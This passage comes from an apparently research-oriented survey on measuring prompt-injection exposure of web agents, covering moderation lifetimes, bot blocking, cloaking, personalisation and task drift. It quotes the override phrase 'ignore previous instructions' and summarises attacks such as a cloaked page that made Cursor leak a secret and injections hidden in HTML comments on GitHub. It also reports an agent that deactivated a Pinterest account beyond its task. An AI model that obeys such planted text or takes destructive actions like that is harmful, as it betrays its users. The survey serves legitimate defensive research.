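Moreno, Pastrana and colleagues (2023) timed removals more precisely on Tripadvisor in *Reviewing War*. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, people used the site's travel forums for the two countries to share news of the war and get around Russian censorship. The researchers' crawler visited these forums every hour for two months. Tripadvisor replaces a removed post with a notice that gives the reason but not the time, so the researchers could use the first visit on which the notice appeared to date the removal to within about an hour.

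| Removed by Tripadvisor's administrators | Number | Median time online | Mean time online |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single posts | 38 | 1 day 15 hours | 2 days 16 hours |
| Whole threads | 31 | 2 days 17 hours | 7 days 23 hours |
| All | 69 | 2 days 8 hours | 5 days 1 hour |

The means are well above the medians because some threads lasted much longer than the rest. A test that ran for a single afternoon would have ended before the administrators reached most of these items. However, all 69 are items that the administrators removed, so their lifespans give an idea of F(t) for posts about the war but don't show what share of posts survived.

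The notices also helped to separate moderation from other causes, such as the 121 posts that disappeared at their authors' request over the whole study. Removal is harder to measure without such notices. For Google Maps, Moreno and colleagues had to estimate when a review was removed from the last visit that found it. They could not measure removals at all on VK, Russia's largest social network, because they could see only the most recent messages. A missing message might have been deleted or just too old to appear.

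Whether two days is long enough for an attack depends on when the victims arrive. In the Facebook study, 78.1% of ordinary posts that stayed up got at least 80% of their total engagement within one day. Removing a post on the second day would therefore come too late to prevent most of the harm from an attack on people who follow a news page. But an agent that finds old threads through a search engine may arrive months later, so the same removal could prevent most attacks on such agents.

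Moderators also respond to new threats. After early publicity about Zhang and colleagues' work on deep-research agents, several online communities reported being targeted with content meant to manipulate AI answers, and they changed their moderation. A survival rate measured before such a change could be too high for later tests.

### Injections that other people planted

Researchers can also look for injections already on the web and measure how long they last. Khodayari and colleagues searched about half of the October 2025 release of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. That half contained 1.2 billion web addresses on 24.8 million hosts (roughly, websites). They looked for 3,963 phrases such as "ignore previous instructions" and added matches from Censys and Shodan, two search engines for internet-connected machines. After they discarded tutorials, news stories and other harmless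 matches, 15,387 injections remained.

About eight pages in a million in Common Crawl contained an injection. That is a minimum, because searching for known phrases misses attacks written as believable stories and would probably miss the reply about vacuum cleaners.

In January 2026, the researchers reloaded the pages whose injections were in HTML elements, the parts of the code that hold a page's ordinary content. Of 4,608 such injections, 1,583 (34%) were gone, and another 86 were on pages that would not load. Some listings had expired, and some forms or other content had changed. A site might also have hidden the text from an automated browser, so the researchers checked pages by hand in an ordinary browser window. The 34% excludes most injections, which were in places such as page headers and metadata.

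For each Common Crawl page with an injection, Khodayari and colleagues also searched the Internet Archive for copies from 3, 6 and 12 months earlier.

| Time before October 2025 | Pages with an archived copy | Archived copies that already held an injection |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 9,236 | 8,600 (93.1%) |
| 6 months | 8,896 | 6,877 (77.3%) |
| 12 months | 8,620 | 5,672 (65.8%) |

They conclude that injections are highly durable. Many of those in the crawl clearly were, but these percentages describe the ages of the injections that survived, not the survival rate. Suppose attackers planted 1,000 comments in October 2024 and moderators deleted 900 within a day. A crawl in October 2025 would find at most 100. If all 100 were still there, the archive would show that every one was already up a year earlier, so the look-back figure would be 100% even though only 10% of the comments had survived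 the year.

The January check has a milder form of the same problem. It follows text forward in time, but it starts with text that was still up when the crawl ran. A crawl is much more likely to catch text that stays up for years than text that stays up for an hour. A new post must also survive its first few days, when moderators make most of their removals.

The figures are an even weaker guide to forums, because users placed few of the injections. Site operators placed 80.6% of the Common Crawl injections. Another 17.6% were in material that platforms host for other organisations, such as job advertisements. Only 1.8%, or 220 injections, came from user comments and posts. No moderator reviews an operator's own text, and it stays until the operator changes it. The 9,676 Common Crawl pages with injections belonged to only 285 hosts, so one operator's decision can also affect many pages at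 once.

Nakibly and Babo's GitHub study used a setting closer to a moderated platform. Anyone with an account can file a bug report, and the people who run the project can delete it. On November 10, 2026, the researchers checked their 43 attacks again, about seven weeks to 13 months after posting them. They found 34 intact, one edited and eight deleted.

One account had filed 11 reports in its own projects as bait for other people's agents, and seven of the eight deletions were among these. Of the other 32 attacks, 30 were intact, including several in well-known projects run by Google, Microsoft and OpenAI.

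That high survival rate may not carry over to forums. All 43 attacks were in HTML comments, which are notes in the text that GitHub does not display, so people reading the page had no reason to object. Forums usually offer fewer ways to hide text, although Reddit has a spoiler tag, and a moderator is more likely to remove an instruction that everyone can see. The rate may also be an overestimate, because Nakibly and Babo would have missed any attack that disappeared before they or their data source could collect it.

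## How often do websites block the agent before it reaches the injection?

A planted reply that survives moderation has no effect if the forum blocks the agent. A detailed count from October 2026 found that most websites blocked almost no runs, while a few blocked almost all of them. The count comes from a test of how well agents complete ordinary tasks, not from a prompt injection test.

### How a website recognises an automated visitor

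Many websites rely on an outside company to block bots. One of the largest is Cloudflare, whose servers sit between a website and its visitors and can refuse a request before the website receives it. More than 20% of web domains are behind Cloudflare, according to Lee and Becker's post on the company's blog, *Your site, your rules*. A change to Cloudflare's software can therefore affect many of the sites in a test at once.

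Detection software looks at several kinds of evidence:

- The network address shows roughly where a request comes from. Most people browse from a home, office or phone connection, while research agents often run on rented servers in a data centre.
- The browser has recognisable characteristics, such as its version, screen size and fonts. Programs also differ in how they set up an encrypted connection. TinyFish's *the structured surface*, a company newsletter, mentions a June 2026 study that used network and encryption signals to tell agents apart.
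- Each request includes a declared identity, a line of text that names the browser or bot. Well-behaved bots give their own name.
- The request rate is often higher for a program than for a person, especially when many runs share one address.
- Behaviour on the page differs too. People pause, scroll unevenly and move the mouse in curves.

The software usually combines the clues because no single one is conclusive. For example, someone on a company network may share an address with thousands of colleagues.

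If a visitor looks automated, the site may show a CAPTCHA, hold the visitor on a waiting page while a script checks the browser, refuse the request, or serve the page with some content missing. A refusal is easy to spot in a recording of the run, but missing content is harder to spot because the agent seems to have reached the thread and may complete its task without receiving the planted reply.

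Some rules work only if the agent cooperates. Many sites publish a robots.txt file, which lists pages that bots should not visit. In Digiday's *Reuters and Time adopt bot-blocking whitelists to rein in AI crawlers*, a Reuters executive calls this file "non-binding". *Permission Manifests for Web Agents* (2026) proposes a similar file that would tell agents which actions a site permits, and predicts that many agents would comply. An agent that stayed out because of such a file would never see the injection, even though the site had not blocked it.

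### Blocking is concentrated on a few sites

In *Back to Basics*, Pham-Dinh, Ishmam and colleagues (2026) trained a small browser agent and tested it on two established sets of live-web tasks, WebVoyager (643 tasks on 15 websites) and Online-Mind2Web (300 tasks on 136 websites). To find out which sites blocked their network, they ran two versions of the agent on both full sets and counted the runs whose final answer reported a gate, such as a Cloudflare check, a CAPTCHA, a press-and-hold button or an "access denied" page.

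On WebVoyager, 93% of the 86 runs on Cambridge Dictionary ended at a Cloudflare check, compared with at most 2.4% of runs on each of the other 14 sites.

On Online-Mind2Web, Pham-Dinh and colleagues excluded every site where at least half of the runs ended at a gate. This removed nine sites, which accounted for 20 of the 300 tasks. On the remaining sites, only 5 of 560 runs ended at a gate, all on apartments.com.

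| Online-Mind2Web site | Tasks | Runs that ended at a gate | Set aside? |
|---|---|---|---|
| google.com/shopping | 4 | 8 of 8 | Yes |
| target.com | 2 | 3 of 4 | Yes |
| drugs.com | 8 | 9 of 16 | Yes |
| cvs.com | 1 | 2 of 2 | Yes |
| phys.org | 1 | 1 of 2 | Yes |
| Four other sites | 4 | 8 of 8 | Yes |
| apartments.com | 8 | 5 of 16 | No |
| All remaining sites | 272 | 0 of 544 | No |

Of the 600 runs, 36 (6%) ended at a gate, but hardly any site had a rate near 6%. The nine sites that Pham-Dinh and colleagues set aside accounted for 31 of the 36.

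The admission rate for a whole test is an average over its sites. Write w for the share of runs that take place on a site and a for the share of those runs that the site admits. Then, adding up over all the sites,

admission rate = sum of (w × a)

For Online-Mind2Web, this comes to 94%. A researcher testing injections on one forum cannot use that figure as P(A | T), because the forum's own rate may be close to 0% or 100%.

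When a few sites account for most of the blocking, the share of runs lost also varies widely between small tests. Suppose a researcher does ten runs on each of ten sites, and each site has a 7% chance of blocking all of its runs. The average loss is 7% of runs, but about 48% of such tests would lose none and the rest would lose at least a tenth. The researcher could make the result steadier by adding sites, but not by adding runs on the same ten, since a blocked site would block those too.

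The rates for individual sites are rough. Six of the nine excluded sites had only one task, and so only two runs. A site that blocks half of its visits at random would block both runs a quarter of the time, so "2 of 2" doesn't show that a site always blocks agents. The larger samples from drugs.com and apartments.com suggest that some sites block intermittently. On such a site, a researcher could check by hand that the agent gets in and still lose a third of the runs to blocking.

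The list of blocked sites is also specific to one set-up. Pham-Dinh and colleagues describe them as sites that restrict access from their network, and a laboratory with a different address or browser could get a different list. They left the blocked sites out of their reported scores, so those scores cover only the sites that remained. They also removed some outdated tasks.

### What the count may have missed

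Pham-Dinh and colleagues counted a gate only if the agent's final answer reported one. This seems to have worked on Cambridge Dictionary, where they say the Cloudflare check appeared on nearly every visit and 93% of final answers mentioned it. The agent could evidently recognise and report a full-page check.

The count may have been less reliable on other sites. An agent that meets a gate halfway through a task could find the information on another site and answer without mentioning the gate, or it could run out of steps before giving a final answer. A closely related version of the agent reached its limit on planning turns in 30% of Online-Mind2Web runs. Some of those runs may have involved gates that the count missed, so the 6% is probably too low.

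An agent's failure to mention that a website blocked it is especially misleading in an injection test. The agent looking for vacuum cleaners might meet a CAPTCHA on the forum, go to a shop's website instead and return a sensible comparison. A researcher who reads only that answer would probably record a successful defence, because the agent completed the user's task without following the attacker's instructions. The browser's record of loaded pages would show that the agent never opened the thread containing the injection.

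Pham-Dinh and colleagues also left out CAPTCHAs at login and sign-up because a task might not need an account, but many injection attacks do need one. The Reddit attack on Comet, for example, ends with the agent posting a reply. A CAPTCHA at that point would lower the success rate per exposure rather than the exposure rate, so researchers need to know when a CAPTCHA appeared as well as whether one did.

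How often an agent is blocked also depends on what it does when it meets a bot check. Pham-Dinh and colleagues had a rule against solving CAPTCHAs or otherwise getting past bot checks, so the agent stopped work on a site if a check appeared and did not go away. Some commercial agents instead hand the browser back to the user, who can complete the check. The agent then continues to the page and may read the injection. A test of the same product with no user present would record that visit as blocked.

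### A large test can cause its own blocking

Pham-Dinh and colleagues noticed that bot checks became more frequent as they sent more requests from one address, so on Online-Mind2Web they allowed only one run at a time on each site and waited two minutes between runs. They don't report how much this reduced the blocking, but bot checks were rare on most sites with the rule in place.

Statistical methods for comparing success rates usually assume that runs are independent, but they aren't if the first 39 runs cause the fortieth to meet a CAPTCHA. Suppose a researcher tests two agents that each obey the injection 40% of the time they see it. The first agent visits the forum 50 times without being blocked. The forum's software then reacts to this traffic by blocking half of the second agent's visits. Measured over all visits, the injection succeeds 40% of the time against the first agent and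 20% against the second, although both are equally easy to hijack.

Agents also differ in how much traffic they create. In Pham-Dinh and colleagues' experiments, the untrained model took a median of 100 steps per run on Online-Mind2Web. After they trained it on short exercises, it took 14, mainly because it stopped too early. Not every step sends a request to the site, but a slow or confused agent is likely to load more pages and may set off more checks. A weaker agent could then look more resistant to injection because the site blocks it before it reaches the thread.

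The two-minute wait to avoid the bot gate adds little time on Online-Mind2Web, where the average site has about two tasks and the agent can visit other sites in the meantime. It adds much more to an injection test on a single forum, which gives moderators more time to delete the injection. If each run lasts five minutes, 500 runs with two-minute gaps take about 58 hours, slightly longer than the median time that removed war-related posts and threads stayed up on Tripadvisor in the study by Moreno and colleagues.

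Other customers' behaviour can also get a researcher's agent blocked. Many customers of a commercial agent may share the same servers, so a website can see which agent is visiting but not which person sent it. If the site blocks the agent because of one customer, it blocks them all. Rijo (2026), in *Websites pay for nearly all 14 AI agent problems, Cloudflare argues*, reports that sites can now act against one account behind a shared agent using a hashed user ID, a code that stands for the account without naming its holder. Where sites use such codes, other customers should disrupt a researcher's runs less, but a site could also link all of those runs to one account more easily.

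### Restrictions that arrived in 2026

In July 2026 Cloudflare divided AI traffic into three main categories: search, training and agents. Lee and Becker explain that the agent category covers automated visits on a person's behalf, usually in real time. It includes services that fetch a page to answer a chatbot user's question and agents that operate a browser, such as Gemini or Claude using Chrome.

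Cloudflare announced that from September 15 it would block the training and agent categories by default on pages with advertisements, for all domains new to its network. It would still allow search crawlers. Its reasoning is that an advertisement is a sign that the owner wants a person to see the page.

According to Lacsina's *Millions of websites could start blocking AI bots today*, the new defaults began on that date. They also covered existing customers on the free plan who had not chosen their own settings. Owners can still allow agents everywhere, block them everywhere, or block them only on pages with advertisements. The article appeared on the first day, so it cannot show how many agents the change has stopped since.

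The default affects sites that carry advertisements, as forums and review sites often do. But an established forum on a paid plan keeps the rules its owner chose, so the change probably matters most on small and new sites. A researcher who registers a domain for an injection test and puts it behind Cloudflare also gets the new default. If the test page includes advertisements to imitate a commercial site, Cloudflare may block the agent from it until the researcher changes the setting.

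The July announcement could also have made threads harder to find. Cloudflare planned to block crawlers that combine search with training, such as Googlebot, on sites that disallow training. A forum that blocked Google's crawler might eventually have dropped out of the search results that agents use to find threads. In August, *Cloudflare blocks opaque AI crawlers from sites that disallow training* (Rijo, 2026) reported that domains funded by advertising would disallow training by default. On September 15, Cloudflare's *Have it both ways* (2026) introduced controls that let owners disallow training and still appear in search, under a model shared with Apple, Google and Microsoft. These controls apply to crawlers and don't give a visiting agent access to a page.

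Large companies have also set their own rules for agents. Slashdot's *Websites Are Closing Their Doors to AI Agents* (2026) quotes an October report in The Verge that users of agents including Meta's Muse, xAI's Grok, OpenAI's Dots and Instinct could no longer complete tasks on well-known sites. Amazon said that Muse's continued access violated its policies, and users reported that the other three did not work there either. Yelp told TechCrunch that it admits only agents that pay for its data licensing programme. Some users also said that Cars.com and Amtrak no longer worked with agents that used to have access.

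Of these, Yelp's rule affects exposure most directly, because its pages are mostly reviews by strangers. A fake review on Yelp can reach an agent whose maker pays for access but should not reach one whose maker doesn't. A test of the two agents on Yelp would then reflect whose maker pays for access as much as any difference in security.

The banks' restrictions, by contrast, rarely prevent an agent from reading an injection, because strangers can't post comments inside a customer's account. Cohen (2026), in *Schwab CEO says firm is blocking rogue AI agents from client accounts*, reports that Charles Schwab stops agents that try to log in on a client's behalf. JPMorgan Chase also keeps outside agents away from customer accounts. These blocks could still prevent the theft that an injection elsewhere was meant to cause, such as a transfer from a Schwab account.

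InternetUA's *Необхідні обмеження. Банки США блокують ШІ-агентам доступ до фінансових рахунків клієнтів* (2026) reports that attempts at Schwab are still few, with its chief executive putting the number at dozens a week. Schwab also plans to let outside language models view balances, but not move money, through a controlled connection. An agent using this connection would not have to load the bank's web pages.

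Some blocks are accidental. Parvez (2026), in *Why Some Websites Are Blocking AI Agents From Accessing The Web*, notes that detection software may mistake an agent for a scraper, a program that copies a site's content in bulk. InternetUA's Ukrainian summary of that article, *Обмеження та заборони. Сайти блокують ШІ-агентів через ризики для безпеки та бізнесу* (2026), gives the example of Muse meeting checks at Walmart. Meta has partnered with Walmart to let Muse shop there, and the checks were not designed to stop it, so even a formal agreement between two companies does not guarantee that the agent gets in.

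It can be hard to tell a deliberate block from an accidental one. The Verge wrote that Delta Air Lines was preventing agents from booking tickets. The Ukrainian summary adds that Delta told TechCrunch it has no system for bookings through outside agents, without confirming that it blocks any on purpose. The difference matters to anyone planning a second test, because an accidental block may disappear when somebody adjusts the detection software, whereas a deliberate one may last until the companies reach an agreement or a court intervenes. For example, Amazon's lawsuit against Perplexity over the Comet browser is still open, although a federal appeals court lifted an earlier order against Perplexity in August 2026.

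### Research agents and commercial products

Researchers often test a language model through a harness, software that connects the model to a browser and records what it does. The company that made the model may also sell a finished agent built on it. A website can treat the harness and the agent differently because its response depends on the network, the browser and the declared identity rather than the model.

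Cloudflare's verified bot system is one cause. To get a bot verified, its operator has to represent itself honestly and not abuse its access. Cloudflare blocks unverified bots by default, so a harness that openly declares itself but is unverified may fail where a verified product succeeds. Verification used to be enough to get a bot in by default. Since July 2026, as Lee and Becker explain, the site must also allow the bot's category. On a page where the owner blocks agents, the verified product should fail too.

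Some publishers admit only bots on an approved list. Digiday reports that People Inc. blocked about 2,100 user agents (the names that bots and browsers declare) when it used a blocklist, and over 30,000 after it switched to an approved list. A publisher is unlikely to have approved a new research harness it hasn't heard of.

A declared name is weak evidence of identity, because any program can send any name. Cloudflare's *Building an open Agentic Internet* describes a stronger method called Web Bot Auth, in which a bot signs its requests with a secret key and the website checks the signature against a public key. A company that runs a commercial agent can set this up once for all its customers. Researchers could also set it up for a harness, but a signature proves only who is visiting, and the site can still block that visitor.

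Other agents, like the ChatGPT extension for Chrome, run in the user's own browser. Their requests come from the user's normal address, in a browser that may already be logged in and may have visited the site for years. Cloudflare's agent category includes these agents in principle, but when a person and an agent take turns in the same browser, detection software has less evidence to tell them apart. Lee and Becker acknowledge that bot traffic is blending with human traffic. A harness usually starts each run in a browser with no history, which is good experimental practice but may look more suspicious to the site.

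Cloudflare and several partners, including Google, Microsoft and Mozilla, have announced a system that would let a site issue an anonymous token to a person it knows from logins or purchases. The person's agent could then present the token to other sites as evidence that it is acting for a real customer. If sites adopt these tokens widely, the gap between how they treat real users' agents and test agents could grow, because a new test account has no history of logins or purchases to qualify it for a token.

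Sites may sometimes block a commercial product more often than a research harness, because a well-known agent is easier to single out, as Amazon did with Muse. Amazon is one of the 15 sites in WebVoyager, and at most 2.4% of Pham-Dinh and colleagues' runs there ended with a report of a gate. Their browser identified itself as ordinary desktop Chrome, not as a named agent. This comparison is only suggestive, because the WebVoyager tasks on Amazon mostly involve finding products, while the users of commercial agents often wanted to buy something. The runs may also have taken place before Amazon tightened its rules. Measuring the difference properly would require sending the harness and the product to the same pages, with the same tasks, on the same days.

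## Does the agent see the same page as the researcher?

A site that lets the agent in may still serve it a page without the planted reply. Two people who open the same forum thread at the same time can see different top replies, advertisements and layouts. These differences mostly affect whether the served version contains the text (V in the formula), and sometimes whether the agent reads it (R).

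### Why two visits differ

Much of the variation is personalisation, which means serving different content to different visitors according to account, place, device, history or random assignment. Most kinds of variation could separate an agent from an injection:

- Logging in can open members-only threads and apply a member's own settings. A signed-out agent would miss a reply in a thread that only members can open, and a signed-in agent would miss one by an author its account has muted.
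- Location, which sites infer from the network address, can decide which national version of a shop opens, and each version may have its own reviews.
- Browsers state a preferred language with every request. A site might list reviews in that language first, or translate the injection into words that influence the agent less.
- On a phone-sized screen, a forum may fold long threads behind a "show more" button that the agent never presses.
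- A site that remembers browsing history may hide threads the visitor has already read, so a second run from the same browser could miss what the first run found.
- Advertisers often bid for each slot as the page loads. An injection inside an advertisement reaches the agent only if that advertisement wins, and reloading the page can bring up another one.
- Sites try out designs by assigning visitors at random to different versions (A/B tests), and one version might leave out the comments.
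- Forums and search engines may rank replies and threads differently for each visitor, so a reply near the top of the researcher's page may be buried on the agent's.

The agent's own clicks can also change what a page loads. Sakib, Akram and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Landing Page*, logged what one browser agent did on popular websites. The agent frequently accepted cookies, and pages then loaded additional scripts from outside companies. An injection in an advertisement that loads only after consent would reach an agent that accepts cookies but not one that rejects them.

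An agent's clicks can also affect later runs, because sites store account settings on their own servers and clearing the browser doesn't reset them. In *WebSP-Eval*, Ramesh, Nayak and colleagues tested agents on the privacy and security settings of live sites. They built a browser extension to restore the starting state before each run, since creating a new account every time would not scale. In one run, Gemini 2.5 Flash deactivated a Pinterest account when its task was only to sign out. A mistake like that in an injection test would change what the agent could see in every later run on the same account.

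### Separating personalisation from noise

Pages also vary by chance, so a difference between the agent's page and the researcher's does not prove that the site treats them differently. Hannák, Sapieżyński and colleagues (2017) accounted for this in *Measuring Personalization of Web Search*, an extension of their 2013 study, by measuring how often identical visitors received different results.

They recruited 200 people with Google accounts and 100 with Bing accounts, and each person's browser ran 80 searches. Whenever a query went out, software sent the same query from two new accounts with identical settings. The search engine had no reason to tailor its results to one new account and not the other, so any disagreement between them was noise. Disagreement between the user and a new account was noise plus personalisation. Therefore:

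personalisation = P(user and new account differ) − P(two new accounts differ)

Here "differ" means showing different results at the same position on the page. Averaged over positions, personalisation accounted for a difference of 11.7 percentage points on Google and 15.8 on Bing. Personalisation was weaker near the top of the page than near the bottom, so an agent that opens the first result is more likely to reach the same page as the researcher than one that works down the list.

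The subtraction works only if everything else is equal. Hannák and colleagues sent their queries to a fixed address for each search engine, because different data centres could return different results. They also waited 11 minutes between searches, because on Google one search could affect the next for about ten minutes. When a search for "hawaii" was followed immediately by one for "urban outfitters", a clothing chain, Google showed the chain's shops in Hawaii, although the request came from Boston. An agent that runs several test tasks in one session could find different threads depending on the order of the tasks.

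The researchers created accounts that differed in one feature at a time and ran 120 queries a day for 30 days. Login state and location had a measurable effect on the results, but browser, age, gender, and past searches and clicks did not. Searching Google from another US state typically changed one result on the page, while logging in changed only the order of the results.

An agent on a rented server can get search results for the wrong country. Nine of 22 machines that the researchers rented from Amazon in Virginia received British results, probably because Google had the wrong location for their IP addresses. An agent searching for vacuum cleaners from one of those machines might never find the thread.

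The method is still useful, but the percentages are a poor guide to current rates because the measurements date from 2012 and 2013, and search engines have changed a lot since then.

### Twin browsers in an injection test

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether the vacuum cleaner reply reaches signed-in agents as often as signed-out ones. The researcher opens the thread in three browsers at the same moment, saves the page each one receives, and repeats this 100 times. Two browsers are signed out and have identical settings, and the third differs only in being signed in.

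Suppose each twin gets the reply in 90 of 100 rounds and the signed-in browser gets it in 60. If chance affects each browser separately, the twins will disagree in about 18 rounds, and the signed-in browser will disagree with each twin in about 42. A researcher without the second twin might blame the login for all 42. Subtracting the 18 that chance explains leaves 24. Disagreement doesn't show which browser missed the reply, so an injection test should also report the drop from 90% to 60%.

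A site running an A/B test usually keeps a visitor in the same group, perhaps for weeks, so a chance difference can persist across visits. If half of all visitors get a version with folded replies, the signed-in browser and a given twin have an even chance of landing in different groups. They would then disagree in all 100 rounds, which would look like a very strong effect of logging in. Comparing the twins would reveal the mistake only if they had landed in different groups from each other. The researcher therefore needs several sets of accounts, because 100 reloads by one account sample the site's group assignment only once.

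The comparison is cleanest if the browsers load a fixed address without the language model. Two copies of the same agent may choose different links even on identical pages, which would make it hard to tell whether a difference came from the site or from the agent's choices. Identical browsers acting at the same time may still look automated and trigger a bot gate.

### Automated and ordinary browsers

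Web measurement research gives some idea of how large the differences are. None of the studies below planted an injection, and most counted the advertisements, trackers and other files that a page loads.

*The Blind Men and the Internet* (Jueckstock, Sarker and colleagues, 2019) compared simultaneous visits to 5,000 popular domains from a university, a home, an Amazon data centre and the anonymity network Tor. Apart from Tor, it found no dramatic differences, but some outside companies' content was consistently missing from the Amazon visits. The same group's *Towards Realistic and Reproducible Web Crawl Measurements* (2021) compared browsers as well as networks, on 25,000 domains. An automated browser with default settings missed up to 19% of the advertising and tracking domains that a more realistic one encountered, and the choice of network had a similar but smaller effect. *Reproducibility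 and Replicability of Web Measurement Studies* (Demir and Große-Kampmann, 2022) also found that the number of trackers identified could vary by 25% with the browser's configuration.

Some of this variation would occur even with identical browsers. *On the Similarity of Web Measurements Under Different Experimental Setups* (Demir, Hörnemann and colleagues, 2023) compares five Firefox set-ups run in parallel, two of them identical. Only 52% of the items that pages loaded appeared in all five, and 24% appeared in just one. Even the identical pair could get significantly different results. One set-up did not imitate a user's key presses. This strongly affected the results, because many pages load more content as the visitor scrolls. The researchers kept only pages that all five set-ups had loaded successfully, so failed visits do not explain the differences.

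These figures are most relevant to injections in advertisements, which come from the same outside companies. A forum reply is usually part of the page's main text and is probably much more stable.

Browser agents also differ from the simpler crawlers in these studies. On pages that 26 participants had also visited, Sakib and colleagues found that agents encountered 82–87% of the tracking organisations the participants had, compared with 58–68% for crawlers that follow fixed rules. But about half of what the agents recorded did not appear in the participants' visits. The agents had browsed weeks earlier, which may explain part of the mismatch. Even so, an agent may load content that a person would not, as well as missing some that a person would see.

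### Pages made for agents

Cloaking means deliberately serving one version of a page to some kinds of visitor and another version to the rest. Spammers have long used it to show search engines a different page from the one people see. People who clicked on the search result could notice the trick, but an agent's user may see only the agent's answer.

Zychlinski (2025), in *A Whole New World*, demonstrated an attack of this kind on an internal test website. The site showed human visitors ordinary documentation for programmers, but when it recognised an agent, it served a page asking the agent to prove its identity with a secret stored on the user's machine. The attack succeeded against Cursor, a coding tool, with all three models tested, which came from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Zychlinski doesn't give the number of runs, and a coding tool on a purpose-built site is quite different from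 a browser agent on the open web. The test still shows that an agent can receive and obey an injection that a person opening the same address would not see.

The best evidence on how often sites do this comes from *Agent-Targeted Cloaking on the Web* (Chen, Chen and Karray, 2026). They requested pages from thousands of popular sites under the names of AI agents and, within a minute or two, as an ordinary Chrome browser, keeping all other settings the same. Like Hannák and colleagues, they repeated the ordinary visit to measure how much each page changed on its own.

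A visitor using the name ChatGPT-User got the same page on 74% of sites, an altered page on 5% and a refusal on 21%. About one in 17 of the sites that let the visitor in therefore changed the page. Much of this alteration was unrelated to AI, because an unknown research bot also got altered pages on 2.9% of sites. Using an AI agent's name raised that share by at most 1.7 percentage points.

The repeated visits were needed to correct for noise. Without that correction, the method would have flagged 7.2% of sites as altering the page for an ordinary browser and 7.7–8.9% for the AI names, so nearly all of the apparent cloaking would have been pages changing by chance.

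Chen and colleagues found only four sites that included text addressed to AI in the pages they served AI visitors but not in those they served browsers. One was a major news publisher, which gave every AI visitor a page with a bank's sponsored text but left that text out for ordinary browsers and Google's search crawler. Chen and colleagues also found 77 sites whose pages for AI visitors matched phrases typical of instructions to a model. Of these sites, 76 served the same text to browsers, so a researcher who checked the page code by hand would have found nearly all the matches.

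Malicious cloaking could still be more common than the study found. The requests did not come from the AI companies' own network addresses, so the study would have missed any site that cloaks only for verified agents. It also covered at most three pages per site, without logging in, and an attacker's site is unlikely to be among the popular sites it tested.

A site may be able to recognise an agent that doesn't identify itself. In *FP-Agent*, Wang and Vekaria (2026) asked people and seven browser agents to book flights, shop and use a forum on an instrumented website. Typing, scrolling and mouse movements distinguished the agents from people and from one another. The study's detector recognised all seven agents, whereas Cloudflare's recognised one. A site needs time to observe this behaviour, so it can probably tailor later pages more easily than the first.

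Cloaking causes the most trouble when researchers study injections that other people have planted. If the researcher opens the page and finds nothing, the agent's odd behaviour may look like an ordinary error. Khodayari and colleagues acknowledge that their survey would have missed injections served only to particular agents. Text that had vanished when they reloaded a page was ambiguous for a similar reason.

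When the researchers planted the text themselves, the more likely problem is that the site gives automated visitors a shorter page that leaves out the planted reply. Chen and colleagues found shortened pages about as often for bots with AI names as for the unknown bot, which suggests that most were not aimed at AI agents in particular.

The agent's final answer is a poor way to detect these differences. When Chen and colleagues gave six language models the shortened pages, the answers often differed materially from those based on the browser's version. But answers based on two ordinary copies of the same page also differed materially in up to 25% of comparisons.

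### Identical pages, different inputs

Even when two agents receive the same page, their language models may not receive the same text. Sakib and colleagues ran two agents on the same model. One received text taken from the page's structure and could ask for screenshots, while the other worked from screenshots alone. The first agent could receive white text on a white background, but the second could not. The table shows what each format would normally contain, depending on where the injection is placed.

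| Injection | Screenshot | Page code | Accessibility tree | Extracted plain text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visible reply far down the page | Only after scrolling | Yes, unless cut short | Yes, unless cut short | Yes, unless cut short |
| White text on white | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Note in the code that browsers don't display | No | Yes | No | Usually not |
| Words inside a picture | Yes | No | Only if a description repeats them | No |

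The page's format can also change how the model responds. Khodayari and colleagues took 100 injections from real pages and asked 13 models to summarise each page in four formats, for a total of 5,200 runs.

| Format | Model followed the injection | Run ended in an error |
|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 3.9% | 0.7% |
| Page code | 1.1% | 20.3% |
| Structured snapshot of the displayed page | 1.1% | 3.5% |
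| Complete server response | 0.2% | 25.8% |

They suggest that code and snapshots preserve signs that an instruction was hidden, whereas plain text makes it look like ordinary content. Some models also failed on long inputs, but this explains little of the difference. Excluding failed runs raises the rate only to about 1.4% for page code and about 0.3% for the complete response.

The 3.9% may understate how often models obeyed an injection they had read, because some of the injections were probably missing from the plain text. Many injections in the survey were in HTTP headers, technical information that a server sends ahead of the page, and only the complete response includes those. The experiment also tested models on a summarising task and did not test complete agents.

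The smallest input is a search extract, which was all the deep-research systems in Zhang and colleagues' main experiment received from Reddit. A saved copy of the page does not show which input the agent received, so the researcher also needs a record of what went into the model. Syros and colleagues' software could check this on their replica, but an outsider testing a commercial agent usually cannot see it.

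## How quickly does a live-web test go out of date?

Suppose a researcher repeats the vacuum cleaner test a year later and the attack succeeds half as often. The forum may have a new layout, or new rules for automated visitors like those that several large sites introduced in 2026. The task may have changed because one of the three vacuum cleaners is no longer on sale or a different one is now the best buy. The agent may also have changed, since its maker can update it at any time.

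Drift is the usual name for change over time in a site's content, layout, features or access rules. There seems to be no study of how quickly drift spoils injection tests. The available measurements come from tests of whether agents can complete ordinary tasks on live websites.

### How many tasks expire

Most of the evidence concerns Mind2Web, whose tasks date from 2023. *WebCanvas* (Pan, Kong and colleagues, 2024) rechecked 780 of these tasks about a year after their release and found that 96 (12%) were no longer possible on the live sites. The 780 did not include any task that mentioned a specific date or time, and those are the most certain to expire.

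Pan and colleagues then built a new set of 542 working tasks and kept checking it. Within three months, seven tasks had expired, and the recorded route through the site had changed for another 11. At that pace, about 5% of the tasks would expire in a year, less than half the earlier rate. The new set may have lasted better because the researchers had just removed the tasks that break easily, but seven is a small number to extrapolate from.

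In *An Illusion of Progress?*, the paper that introduced Online-Mind2Web, Xue, Qi and colleagues (2025) checked 650 randomly chosen Mind2Web tasks and found that 47% either no longer worked or had an outdated reference trajectory (the recorded steps for completing the task). They don't say when they checked, but the paper appeared in April 2025, a little under two years after Mind2Web.

*WebForge* (Yuan, Yin and colleagues, 2026) cites both results as evidence of content drift: 12% of tasks expired within one year and nearly half were outdated within two. Different definitions could account for much of the gap, so these figures don't establish that tasks expire much faster in the second year. Xue and colleagues counted a task as outdated if its route was outdated, even if an agent could still complete it another way. In Pan and colleagues' three-month check, 11 tasks had changed routes and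 7 had expired. If the same mix held among Xue and colleagues' tasks, only about 18% would have expired, though these counts are too small to establish the ratio. Xue and colleagues' random sample probably also included tasks with fixed dates, which Pan and colleagues had excluded.

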